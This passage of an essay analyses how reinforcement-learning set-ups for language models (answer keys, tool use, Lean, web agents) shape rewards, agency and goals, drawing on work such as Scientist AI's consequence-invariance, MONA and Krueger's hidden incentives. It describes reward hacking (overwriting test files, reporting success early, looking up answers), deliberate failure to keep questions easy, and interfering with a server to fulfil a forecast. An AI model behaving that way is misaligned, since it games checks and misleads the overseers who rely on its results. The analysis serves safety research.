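Moving the boundary between agent and environment does not by itself change what a model learns. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), on which Abel and colleagues draw, points out that many algorithms behave identically wherever the boundary falls, as long as they represent what they learn in the same way. The boundary does change the theory. If the text is outside the agent, every possible next token has its own long-run value at every point in an answer, whereas only complete answers have values if the text is inside. Mathematical guarantees about learning can hold under one boundary and fail under another.

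The question can still have a definite answer once someone has chosen a frame of reference, just as a car's speed does. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without formally defining a frame, and leave open how to choose one. They suggest that the choice might depend on how well a frame helps to predict or explain behaviour.

A comparison of training methods has to keep the boundary in the same place throughout. The best place is probably around the weights, the sampler and the model's own text, because a developer needs these three to run the model at all and has to connect anything else, such as a search engine or a file system. One can then ask of any training set-up what information crosses the boundary before the model has finished and what changes outside it.

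### From closed questions to live websites

The simplest set-up is a closed-book question, such as one of the mathematics problems used to train R1-Zero. The model received no information after the question, and its answer changed nothing outside the model except a recorded score.

For programming questions, a machine also ran the code the model wrote, so the output had effects, such as using memory and perhaps creating files. The model had already finished its response by then, so it could not use a failed test to fix the code. The training algorithm used the test results as a reward and updated the weights later. The results were therefore not an observation, which a policy receives while it can still act on it.

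This reward becomes an observation if the training program replies "wrong" to a first answer and lets the model try again. The reply carries at most one bit on average, which it reaches when the model is right half the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, the average is about 0.47 bits. How much a "wrong" helps depends on what the model has already worked out. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so a "wrong" rules out one of a thousand candidates for a model that is guessing blindly, but leaves only one for a model that has narrowed the choice to two. Outside the model, only the number of attempts changes.

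Yet the second attempt, unlike a closed-book question, allows what Russell and Norvig call *information gathering*, which means acting in order to change one's later percepts. The model can use its first answer to test a guess, and if the reward depends on eventual success, training can reinforce that use.

A model that uses tools within its chain of thought can receive whole documents from its environment instead of one bit. In its announcement of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used reinforcement learning to train both models to use tools and to reason about when to use them. In the system card, OpenAI says the models search the web, run Python, and crop or transform images while thinking. In one example from the announcement, the model is asked how California's energy use in the coming summer will compare with the year before. It can look up utility data, write a program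 to make a forecast, and draw a graph. If the first search results are not good enough, it can try other searches.

Training that is single-turn in the sense of having one user message can still involve a good deal of interaction. The user sees one question and one reply, but if a turn ends whenever the model calls a tool, that reply can contain several turns.

An interpreter and a search engine supply different kinds of information. The result of a calculation follows from the code, but it can still be very useful. With Python, o4-mini averaged 99.5% on single attempts at the 2025 AIME, and OpenAI warned against comparing this with the scores of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. A search result depends on what other people have put on the web. In tests with browsing, a model could sometimes find the exact answer to a question online, so OpenAI blocked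 certain sites, had another model read every attempt, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong.

The interpreter may also hold state that the model changes. If the developer keeps a session open, variables and files from one call remain available in the next. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how the company built the tools for training, or whether searches during training used the live web or stored pages.

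AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, received a response after each step of a proof. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. AlphaProof receives the current proof state, which lists the established hypotheses and the remaining goals. It proposes a *tactic*, a short command to advance the proof by one step. Lean tries to execute the tactic and returns a new state with updated hypotheses and goals. The episode ends when AlphaProof completes a proof or runs out of time.

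AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the return from a state is minus the number of tactics still to come, and training favours short proofs. When a proof splits into separate subgoals, the return is the lowest of their returns, not the sum. If one subgoal needs three more tactics and another needs seven, the return is −7 rather than −10. A second output of AlphaProof's network estimates this return, and a search program uses the estimates to choose which lines of proof to explore further.

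The proof state is outside AlphaProof's network, and each tactic changes it. It is unusually safe and simple to act on, because Lean responds according to fixed rules and tactics change nothing outside the prover. The search can also try several continuations from the same state, which is impossible after an irreversible action such as sending an email. Still, Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, whereas R1-Zero could build a long argument on a false lemma without receiving any signal that the lemma was false.

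AlphaProof and R1-Zero both trained on mathematics, so the subject matter does not determine whether the training has an environment. Franklin and Graesser make the same point with spell checkers, which are typically not agents when a writer runs them on a finished document, but might be when they monitor typing and correct it on the fly.

Agents that work on websites or other software over many turns are at the far end of the range. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for training such agents on web navigation, online research, games, simulated physical tasks and science experiments. The agent receives an instruction and issues an action. The environment carries out the action and returns its new state, and the agent acts again. After the last turn the environment gives a score between 0 and 1 for how far the agent completed the task.

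Here the model can change things it does not fully see, such as the records behind a web page, and encounter the results several turns later. Xi and colleagues model the transitions as deterministic, so the replies do not depend on chance. They are informative because most of the environment's state is hidden from the agent.

Even these consequences are limited to the agent's current task. For WebArena, a collection of practice websites, the system can restore each web server to its initial state after every episode. Each copy of an environment also serves only one agent.

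### Where each definition draws its line

With the boundary around the weights, the sampler and the model's own text, the older definitions divide the set-ups as follows.

| Training set-up | Receives input and produces output | Output affects later input | Issues commands and interprets feedback | Environment also changes by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book question | Yes | No | No | No |
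| Code tested after submission | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second attempt after "wrong" | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Interpreter during reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lean after each step | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web agent over many turns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on live sites |

Russell and Norvig's broad definition counts every set-up in the table as an agent, along with a calculator. Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition separates the first two set-ups from the rest. This puts the line surprisingly low, between set-ups where the grader's result goes only to the training algorithm and those where the model is also told that its answer was wrong. Their full definition also requires the system to keep running over time and to have its own agenda, so a second attempt does not necessarily make a model an agent.

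The softbot definition fits every set-up from the interpreter upwards. The last column applies a strict reading of Wooldridge and Jennings on reactivity, which requires the environment to change without the model causing it. Most training set-ups fail this test because the environment stays the same until the model acts. Russell and Norvig call such an environment static.

Recent definitions disagree about whether obtaining information counts as an action. Zhang and colleagues formally define agentic RL as requiring more than one step, and they divide an agent's outputs into text, which does not change the external state, and structured actions. A structured action either modifies a physical or simulated environment or obtains new information through a tool, so a read-only web search counts as one.

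*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that has persistent objectives and acts through tools or actuators to affect external systems. It contrasts these with single-turn language models, which don't act directly on external systems. Read strictly, the definition excludes a model that can only look things up, because lookups don't change anything external.

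Both information and the power to change things matter for safety, but in different ways. A model that can only read cannot delete a database, but it can still find information that changes what it writes next, including information its developer never put in the prompt. Training can also reward it for looking. The line for whether training has an environment is better drawn at the first observation, because from then on reinforcement learning can favour an output for what it will reveal. How much damage the model could do is a separate question that depends on what the developer connects to it.

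By that standard, R1-Zero's training had no environment within an episode. The argument from notes shows that a chain of thought does more than delay the answer, but not that anything outside the model responded to it.

### How recent training mixes the set-ups

Developers seldom use only one of these set-ups to train a whole model. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a single run of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, that mixes tool-use and reasoning tasks. The model does the tool-use tasks in a simulated environment and is rewarded according to a list of criteria. It does the reasoning tasks in a real Python environment and is rewarded for correct answers.

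The developers say they used the mixture because agentic tasks also require strong reasoning. They drew 4,000 search and mathematics problems from an existing collection. They worried that bare mathematics problems would fit poorly with tasks that have rich backgrounds, so they had another model rewrite each problem as a scenario. That model then answered each rewritten problem three times, and the developers kept only those for which all three answers agreed.

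Simulated environments are common for practical reasons. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a model for online research, identifies two problems with relying on real environments throughout training: they keep changing, and calls to paid services cost money. Its developers relied on synthetic data and moved some of the agent training ahead of the main post-training, where they gave the model many example *trajectories*, which are records of an agent's successive actions and the results. A model can therefore learn the patterns of interaction before reinforcement learning begins.

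A simulated environment is still an environment. Russell and Norvig argue that whether an environment is real or artificial matters less than how complex the relation is between behaviour, percepts and the performance measure. They apply this even to an environment of keyboard input and screen output. A simulated shop that tracks its stock can give a model more to respond to than a real conveyor belt.

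With so many ingredients, tracing a model's abilities to one of them takes a separate experiment. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports such an experiment. To test whether synthetic agentic tasks help with other tasks, DeepSeek took a version of the model from before reinforcement learning and trained it on those tasks alone, with the long chain of thought switched off to exclude its influence. The model improved on three outside tests of tool use. DeepSeek compared it with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had reinforcement learning only in search and code environments.

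The change also affects how developers organise the work. *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay by a member of the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, observes that attempts in reasoning RL are mostly self-contained and end with a fairly clean check. In agentic RL, the browsers, terminals and search engines become part of the training system. While a coding agent waits for its tests to run, expensive processors stand idle.

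The essay describes reward hacking as the hardest problem in this kind of training. A model with a search tool may learn to look up the answers, and a coding agent may find the later, corrected version of a program in the files it was given. Training on closed-book questions can also reward the wrong thing, through a wrong answer key or a lucky guess, but it gives the model no files to search for the solution.

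## Which consequences the reward depends on

R1-Zero's answers changed nothing outside the model while it was writing them. They did have effects afterwards, first on its training and then, once DeepSeek released the model, on its users. Training can favour an output because of one of these effects only if the reward, or some other part of the training process, depends on that effect.

### Four kinds of consequence

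An output can have consequences for:

- *Later tokens of the same answer.* Choosing a method in the first line changes what the model writes next.
- *The grader.* A program can make its own tests stop early, and a flattering reply can put a human judge in a good mood.
- *Later episodes.* A program can leave files on a shared machine, where later programs may find them.
- *The world after release.* A user may follow the advice, publish the proof or run the program.

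With an exact-match answer key, the only consequences that affect the reward are a token's effects on later tokens, like those of the opening token for method A in the earlier example. The model can't change the key by arguing well for a wrong answer. The key also existed before the model wrote anything, so the reward can't depend on what a user later does with the answer.

Grading against an answer key can still have faults. A program has to find the final answer in the model's output. If it accepted any output that contained the right number, the model could learn to list many numbers, which would exploit the fixed grading rule without changing it.

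Test suites, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's programming questions, give a model more ways to earn the reward. A program can pass by solving the problem, or by listing the expected outputs if the model can guess which inputs the tests will use. It might also overwrite the test file, or report success and stop before the tests run. Either of these would earn the reward by interfering with the grading. Developers can prevent this by keeping the tests where the program can't reach them, and they can wipe the machine after each attempt so that no program leaves behind anything that helps a later one.

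When the grader is a reward model, any wording that raises the score earns a reward, including a confident tone or an instruction to give full marks. One answer doesn't change how the reward model scores the next unless the developer retrains it. But the reward model was trained on people's reactions to earlier answers, so its scores carry some information about what influences people.

A human grader can be charmed or misled, and also remembers earlier answers, so someone who has come to trust the model may check its next answer less carefully. If people try out advice before they score it, the reward also depends on how things went for them.

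The table shows whether an answer can raise a reward through each kind of effect, leaving aside the ordinary effect of training on the weights.

| Grader | Later tokens | The grader | Later episodes | The world after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match answer key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test suite | Yes | If the program can reach the tests | If files survive between attempts | No |
| Fixed reward model | Yes | Yes, through persuasive wording | No | Only through what it learned from past reactions |
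| Person | Yes | Yes, through the person's impression | If the same person grades again | If users' ratings go into further training |

### Shuffling the future

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal condition on what training depends on, called *consequence-invariance*. The paper is about the Predictor, the core of Scientist AI, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The Predictor starts from a prior P₀, which assigns probabilities before any data, and its target is the posterior Pₙ, the prior updated on a fixed dataset of n observations.

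Informally, training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the effects its answers have in use, or for the effects someone predicts or wants them to have. This applies to the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. The predictor may still learn about consequences. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, explain that it can forecast how an action would change the world, but that causing the change does not help it meet its training objective.

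The formal version uses *shuffles* of the future. A shuffle σ is a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. The past includes the dataset and anything that could have caused it. One simple shuffle swaps heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss after the model's release. For a predictor Q, the shuffled predictor σQ answers each query as Q would answer the relabelled query. There are three definitions:

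- A *predictor* Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle σ and every statement y in context x.
- An *objective* J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), so that a predictor and its shuffled version always get the same score.
- A *training process* ν is consequence-invariant if ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁). Here ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that a training step leads from predictor Qₜ₋₁ to predictor Qₜ.

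Suppose a model publishes a forecast q that the next customer will choose shop A over shop B, and the customer is so suggestible that they choose A with probability q. Suppose also that the prior treats the two shops alike, with a high forecast for A no more likely than an equally high one for B. Swapping the shops is then a shuffle, and it turns a predictor that gives A a probability of 0.7 into one that gives A 0.3.

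The posterior probability of A is 0.5, by symmetry. If the objective is the squared distance from the posterior, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 both score 0.2² = 0.04, so the objective passes the test. If shop A's owner instead gives a reward of 1 when the customer chooses A, the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, so this objective fails. Training on it would push the forecast towards 1.

A third objective, which is harder to judge, penalises the forecast by its squared error once the developer has seen where the customer goes. The expected penalty is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an honest forecast of 0.5, 0.21 for 0.7 and 0 for a self-fulfilling forecast of 1. Training would again favour influencing the customer, but swapping the shops doesn't reveal this, because forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 have the same expected penalty. The informal rule does exclude this objective, and Bengio and colleagues warn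 specifically against choosing saved versions by their errors after deployment.

They acknowledge a related gap in the formal definition. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts influence the direction. An invariant predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −5. It can still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

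The paper proves that the posterior itself is consequence-invariant, so a perfectly trained predictor would be too. A predictor that gives the same probability to everything is also consequence-invariant, so invariance doesn't imply accuracy. The paper requires invariance of the training process rather than of every predictor produced during training, since a half-trained predictor makes lopsided errors. It also acknowledges that the condition is hard to test from a model's behaviour.

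### Why rewards for future states are excluded

The condition rules out reinforcement learning whose reward gives the model a preference among future states of the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors, and that few possible predictors make just those errors. Training could reliably find one of those predictors only if it had a signal of when it was getting closer, and a reward for outcomes can provide that signal.

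Bengio and colleagues give the example of a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot. The filter might have to misjudge 100 critical messages per user, or 10,000 in all, to let the chatbot gradually harm 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Real errors are not independent, and they offer the figure only as an illustration.

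Their theorem doesn't assume independence. It bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, of any group of predictors with similar losses. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share. The proof is short if C is assumed to be finite, and the difficult part is showing that C and R are small. They give plausibility arguments for this, including that there is no direct reason for consequence-invariant training to favour the dangerous predictors.

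### Applying the condition to an answer key

Bengio and colleagues wrote these definitions for predictors that assign probabilities to statements. R1-Zero writes answers instead, so applying the definitions to its training goes beyond their work.

When rewards come from an answer key, the training objective is the average reward on a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't depend on anything that happens after the model's release. A shuffle changes only what the past leaves open, so it doesn't change a mathematics problem or its solution. The objective therefore passes the test, but only trivially. It also satisfies the informal rule, provided that the developer doesn't choose between saved versions of the model by how users respond to them.

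Lu and Bengio contrast the Predictor with current frontier models, whose outputs they say are rewarded for their effects after deployment. That description is too broad for R1-Zero, which had a rule-based reward, and fits preference training better. In the Predictor paper, Bengio and colleagues object that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on what evaluators prefer. DeepSeek used preference-based reward models in the last stage of training R1, so the objection applies to R1 more than to R1-Zero.

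But passing the test isn't enough to give R1-Zero the Predictor's safety case, which also depends on other conditions. For example, Bengio and colleagues would not start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, because they think that learning to imitate human writing plausibly means learning to imitate human drives. R1-Zero did start from a pretrained language model, and a reward that ignores consequences does not remove any drives the model learned in pretraining.

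The Predictor's objective also has a different optimum from reward based on an answer key. The Predictor's objective is minimised by the honest posterior, while expected reward is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 60% likely and another 40%. A model that always gives the likelier answer gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that gives each answer as often as it is right gets 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Reward alone therefore favours asserting the likelier answer, and the model gets no extra reward for saying that it is only 60% sure.

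Bengio and colleagues also add a caveat about *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from outputs it has just produced. They write that if the Predictor learned through on-policy interaction with feedback on the results, it would leave the setting they analyse, and training would again select for consequences. The caveat applies only partly to R1-Zero, which learned from its own samples but had no environment within an episode and received its feedback from fixed rules.

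The concern that reinforcement learning trains an agent applies more fully to a model that trains with a live search engine or a file system. The proposed conditions for the Predictor would allow a tool only if it reduces error on the current question, its results enter the Predictor purely as information, and training doesn't teach the Predictor to steer the world through its tool calls. Reinforcement learning that rewards finishing the task can easily violate the last condition, because the model may earn the reward by changing a file.

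### Right answers and results in the world

People debated the same distinction soon after o1 appeared. In December 2024, a forum post, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, argued generally against using reinforcement learning to make models more capable. Seth Herd, who works on aligning agents built from language models, agreed with much of it but replied that the usual worries were "not fully in play". Herd argued that OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to get correct answers to questions, not to get things done in the world.

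The post's author largely accepted this and ranked training a model to accomplish things in the real world as far more dangerous than training it to solve hard mathematics problems, which ranked as more dangerous than plain language modelling. Mathematics is in the middle because difficult problems can reward strategic thinking and superhuman ability even when the solution has no effect on the world. The author also expected real-world training to become common soon.

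Another commenter asked why the post accepted preference training, which is also reinforcement learning. The author answered that preference training adds little ability, and that planning ahead helps much more with solving a complex problem than with writing text a user will like.

That answer shows that the author ranks methods by the skills they demand, not by how far the reward's consequences reach. A ranking by consequences alone would put preference training closer to the real world than mathematics, because preference training rewards an effect on a person and an answer key does not. Both skills and consequences matter, since a model can learn to plan from problems with no outside effects and later use the skill elsewhere. Neither side of the exchange offered experiments to show how often this happens.

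### Rewards that depend on earlier episodes

R1-Zero's reward for one answer did not include the rewards for later answers. Whether training can still favour an answer for its effect on later episodes depends on the algorithm.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.

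They test this with a game in which an agent plays against its previous move. The table gives the agent's reward for each pair of moves.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues hid this incentive to cooperate by setting the discount factor to 0, so that the agent should value only the current reward and defect. Agents trained with plain REINFORCE did defect.

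Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, changed the result. Each learner still optimized only its current reward. But cooperating in one round raised a learner's reward in the next, so learners that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied. With large populations, agents often ended up cooperating.

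Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any such selection. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, again with a discount factor of 0. An agent that mostly repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so its estimated reward for cooperating included reward that came from the previous move.

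These agents are tiny, and in the REINFORCE test the policy is a single adjustable number. The experiments show that a learning process can respond to consequences that its stated objective leaves out, but not how often this happens in training language models.

A similar incentive could arise in reasoning RL. Suppose the developer replaces each question with a harder one as soon as the model solves it reliably. A model that failed on purpose would keep the questions easy and get more reward later. GRPO does not expose the model to this incentive, because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so a deliberate failure scores below a success and becomes less likely. But if the developer ran many copies and selected those with the highest average reward, the copies that had kept their questions easy would have an advantage.

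Developers compare training runs and saved versions, but usually far fewer than population-based training does. Krueger and colleagues found more failures with larger populations and more frequent selection, so occasionally choosing among a few versions probably has a weak effect. A fixed question set also removes this particular incentive, because failing no longer makes later questions easier.

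They also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. In most settings, this reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, but with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still sometimes reached 20%. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made accuracy rise faster but also changed readers' interests more, and context swapping did not work well there.

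### Partial agency and myopia

A learner like GRPO pursues reward through some of its effects and ignores others that would also raise reward. Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* treats this as a general phenomenon and gives the example of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies. A player's strategy affects the result through the moves it produces and through the responses of other players who know the strategy. The equilibrium calculation optimises the effect of the moves and holds the others' responses fixed.

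Demski lists three names for this: myopia, directionality and *stop-gradients*. A stop-gradient is an instruction in machine-learning code that lets a number affect a calculation but prevents training from adjusting whatever produced that number.

*IID vs Myopia* gives one definition of myopia, based on how much each reward should count toward each decision. Under *absolute myopia*, only the decision's own reward counts, while under *episodic myopia*, every reward in the same episode counts and none outside it does. Answer-key training can fit either definition, depending on what is treated as a decision. It is absolutely myopic if the whole answer is one decision, and episodically myopic if each token is a decision, because every token gets credit for the final score.

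This kind of definition leaves out stop-gradients, according to the same discussion. The omission matters in the two-shop forecast. A forecaster that optimizes one score for one forecast is as myopic as possible, but it still gains by influencing the customer if the score depends on what the customer does next. R1-Zero avoided this because the answer key was fixed in advance, not because its training was myopic.

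*MONA* (2025) turns myopia into a training method for agents that take several steps. Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards easy tests in the first step, because they make it simpler to pass in the second. Under the method, each step is trained only on

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The model can still act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Easy tests earn nothing extra unless they also fool the overseer when the model writes them. The method thus exchanges reward hacking over many steps for reward hacking within one step, which should be easier to deal with.

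If a complete answer counts as one step, R1-Zero's training was already this kind of myopic optimisation, with no approval term because there was no later step to approve. But restricting optimisation across answers does not limit how far ahead a model learns to plan within a single answer.

### Inverting the answer key

The remaining test is whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in another way, which is roughly how *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

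The paper's main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can choose to go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left wins it with probability 0.3. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has had time to learn this, it goes left.

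To check that the mouse moves to get the cheese, the experimenter runs a control in which the mouse's choice has no effect, for instance by placing it on a random square whatever it does. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, its earlier response depended on what its choice could achieve. Kenton and colleagues build an algorithm from such experiments and prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies a system's decisions and the outcomes they aim at.

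The same experiment can be run on answer-key training. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 80% of the time. With the normal key, the expected REINFORCE gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the right answer's logit and −0.16 on the wrong answer's. One step of size 1 raises the probability of the right answer to about 85%. If the key is inverted, so that wrong answers earn 1 and right answers earn 0, both gradients change sign and the same step lowers the probability to about 74%.

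The same happens with GRPO. In the earlier group of eight answers, inverting the answer key changes a correct answer's advantage to −1.73 and a wrong answer's to +0.58, so the model learns to give wrong answers.

In the control, each answer gets a random reward unrelated to its content. The expected gradient is then zero, and inverting the answer key makes no difference. By this test, the training system (the model and the algorithm that updates it) is an agent whose aim is the score.

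That aim is narrow. Training adapts to the answer key, not to the facts the key is supposed to record or to anything people do with the answers. If a question asks for a country's capital, and the country moves its capital but the key stays the same, training keeps rewarding the old one. Training would also be unchanged if the right answer to some problem would make a bridge collapse after the model's release.

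In preference training, the reward also depends on how people respond to what they read. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that is scored by a model of its users instead of by real clicks, which an earlier analysis had proposed as a way to remove the incentive to manipulate users. They object that such a model usually learns from past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, both the model and the recommender's policy would be different. The same applies to a reward model trained on human preferences. If people were less easily impressed by confident prose, the reward model would give it lower scores and the chatbot would use less of it.

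If a developer inverts the answer key after training has ended and the weights are frozen, the model gives the right answer as often as before, because the key no longer affects its outputs. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning process is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally is not. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

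Unlike a thermostat, a language model can be told about the change. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt once they hear that their actions have new effects. A developer could write in the prompt that the checker now marks wrong answers as correct. If the model then gave wrong answers, it would have adapted to the new consequences without any change to its weights. Only experiments can show whether reasoning models do this.

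## Whether rewarding correct answers trains a model to pursue goals

Training on an answer key optimizes a model for a high score, but the finished model doesn't necessarily have a high score as its goal. Whether it acquires a goal of its own depends partly on what counts as a goal.

### Preferences that break a symmetry

Economists and computer scientists usually take their definition of an agent from decision theory, the study of choice. An agent can make choices, and it is rational if it acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose whatever gives the highest expected utility. No real system does this perfectly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that proposed Scientist AI, therefore treat agency as a matter of degree and rest it on three pillars:

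- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system and the changes it can make with them. Their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.
- *Goal-directedness* is the drive to pursue goals, and the capacity to hold preferences about the environment.
- *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

They argue that an AI needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Training on an answer key adds intelligence, as R1-Zero's mathematics scores show, but it adds no affordances, because the model still only writes text. Whether it adds goal-directedness is disputed.

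They define a goal-directed agent more precisely as one that "breaks an a priori symmetry", meaning that it favours one of two possible outcomes in its environment when nothing else distinguishes them. For example, the rules of chess don't make a win for one side better than a win for the other, but a chess program prefers its own side to win, and someone could have built it to prefer losing.

Their contrasting case is a classifier trained with log likelihood, which penalises it by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. This training gives the classifier no preference about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, but it would if the developer gave photographs of cats double weight. Suppose the evidence makes "cat" 70% likely. With equal weights, the classifier minimises its expected penalty by giving "cat" a probability of 70%. Double weight on cats raises that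 to 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 82%, even though the evidence is the same.

Bengio and colleagues group language models trained only on human text with ordinary classifiers, but they think that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make a model goal-directed. It is less clear whether training on an answer key does the same.

### What a right-or-wrong reward prefers

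Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model's evidence makes A 70% likely. Under a log score, the model reports a probability q for A and can expect to score

0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.7, where it equals −0.61. It falls to −0.76 at q = 0.9 and to −0.69 at q = 0.5. A right-or-wrong reward instead pushes the model to give the more likely answer, A, every time, as in the earlier 60–40 case.

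The model has no preference for a world in which A is true, even though it now answers A. If the evidence had made B 70% likely, the same reward would have favoured answering B. Swapping A and B in both the world and the answer leaves every reward unchanged. A reward of 3 for a correct A and 1 for a correct B would break this symmetry. If p is the probability of A, answering A would then earn more reward on average whenever 3p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 25%. The model would learn to answer A even when B was 70% likely.

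The ordinary reward is higher when the answer matches the key. The developer could have rewarded mismatches instead, so the reward involves an arbitrary choice between a goal and its negation, which Bengio and colleagues consider crucial to having a goal. That can't be the whole test, though, since a developer could also negate the log likelihood used to train a predictor. It matters more what the rewarded outcome consists of. A won game is a state of the board that the game-playing program's moves bring about. A match depends on both the answer and the fact, and on a closed-book question the model can change only the answer.

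This protection disappears once the model can affect the outcome it is predicting. Suppose a developer asks whether a server will still be running at noon and gives the model the power to shut it down. If the server would otherwise keep running with probability 0.7, answering "yes" and leaving it alone earns 0.7 on average, while shutting it down and answering "no" earns 1. The log score rewards an honest report of 70% if the model leaves the server alone, but shutting it down and reporting 0% would raise the expected score from −0.61 to 0. Under either scoring rule, training would favour interfering with the server unless the model had no way to affect it, much as training favoured influencing the customer in the two-shop forecast.

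### Goals judged from behaviour

Another kind of definition depends only on what a system does, not on how its developer trained it. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Nate Soares (2023) counts an AI as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. People would start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

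Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts with a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather but runs the heater forever if its thermometer sticks at 67°F. Digger wasps do a little better. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a wasp's dead cricket away from her burrow while she was inside checking it. He did this forty times, and each time she dragged the cricket back and checked the burrow again. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

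A system can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. The classifier that counts cats double has a preference, but it overcomes no obstacles to satisfy it. R1-Zero does well on Soares's test within mathematics, because it reaches the right answer from many different questions and often recovers from its own false starts. But these obstacles all arise in its own text, so they provide little evidence of what it would do if something outside got in the way.

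Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind of behaviour in 2024. It is based on how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, perhaps with mistakes, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For the goal of answering correctly in the 70–30 case, a model that says A 70% of the time scores about 0.12 bits, and one that always says A scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two answers. By this measure, the right-or-wrong reward makes the model about eight times as goal-directed.

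A model that always answers A would also score 1 bit for the goal of writing the letter A, so an observer needs questions with different answers to tell the two goals apart. A goal always scores zero if the answers can't affect it, because pursuing it gives no reason to choose one answer over another. An observer therefore can't tell from a model's answers to closed-book questions whether it has such a goal.

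### The argument that this training makes agents

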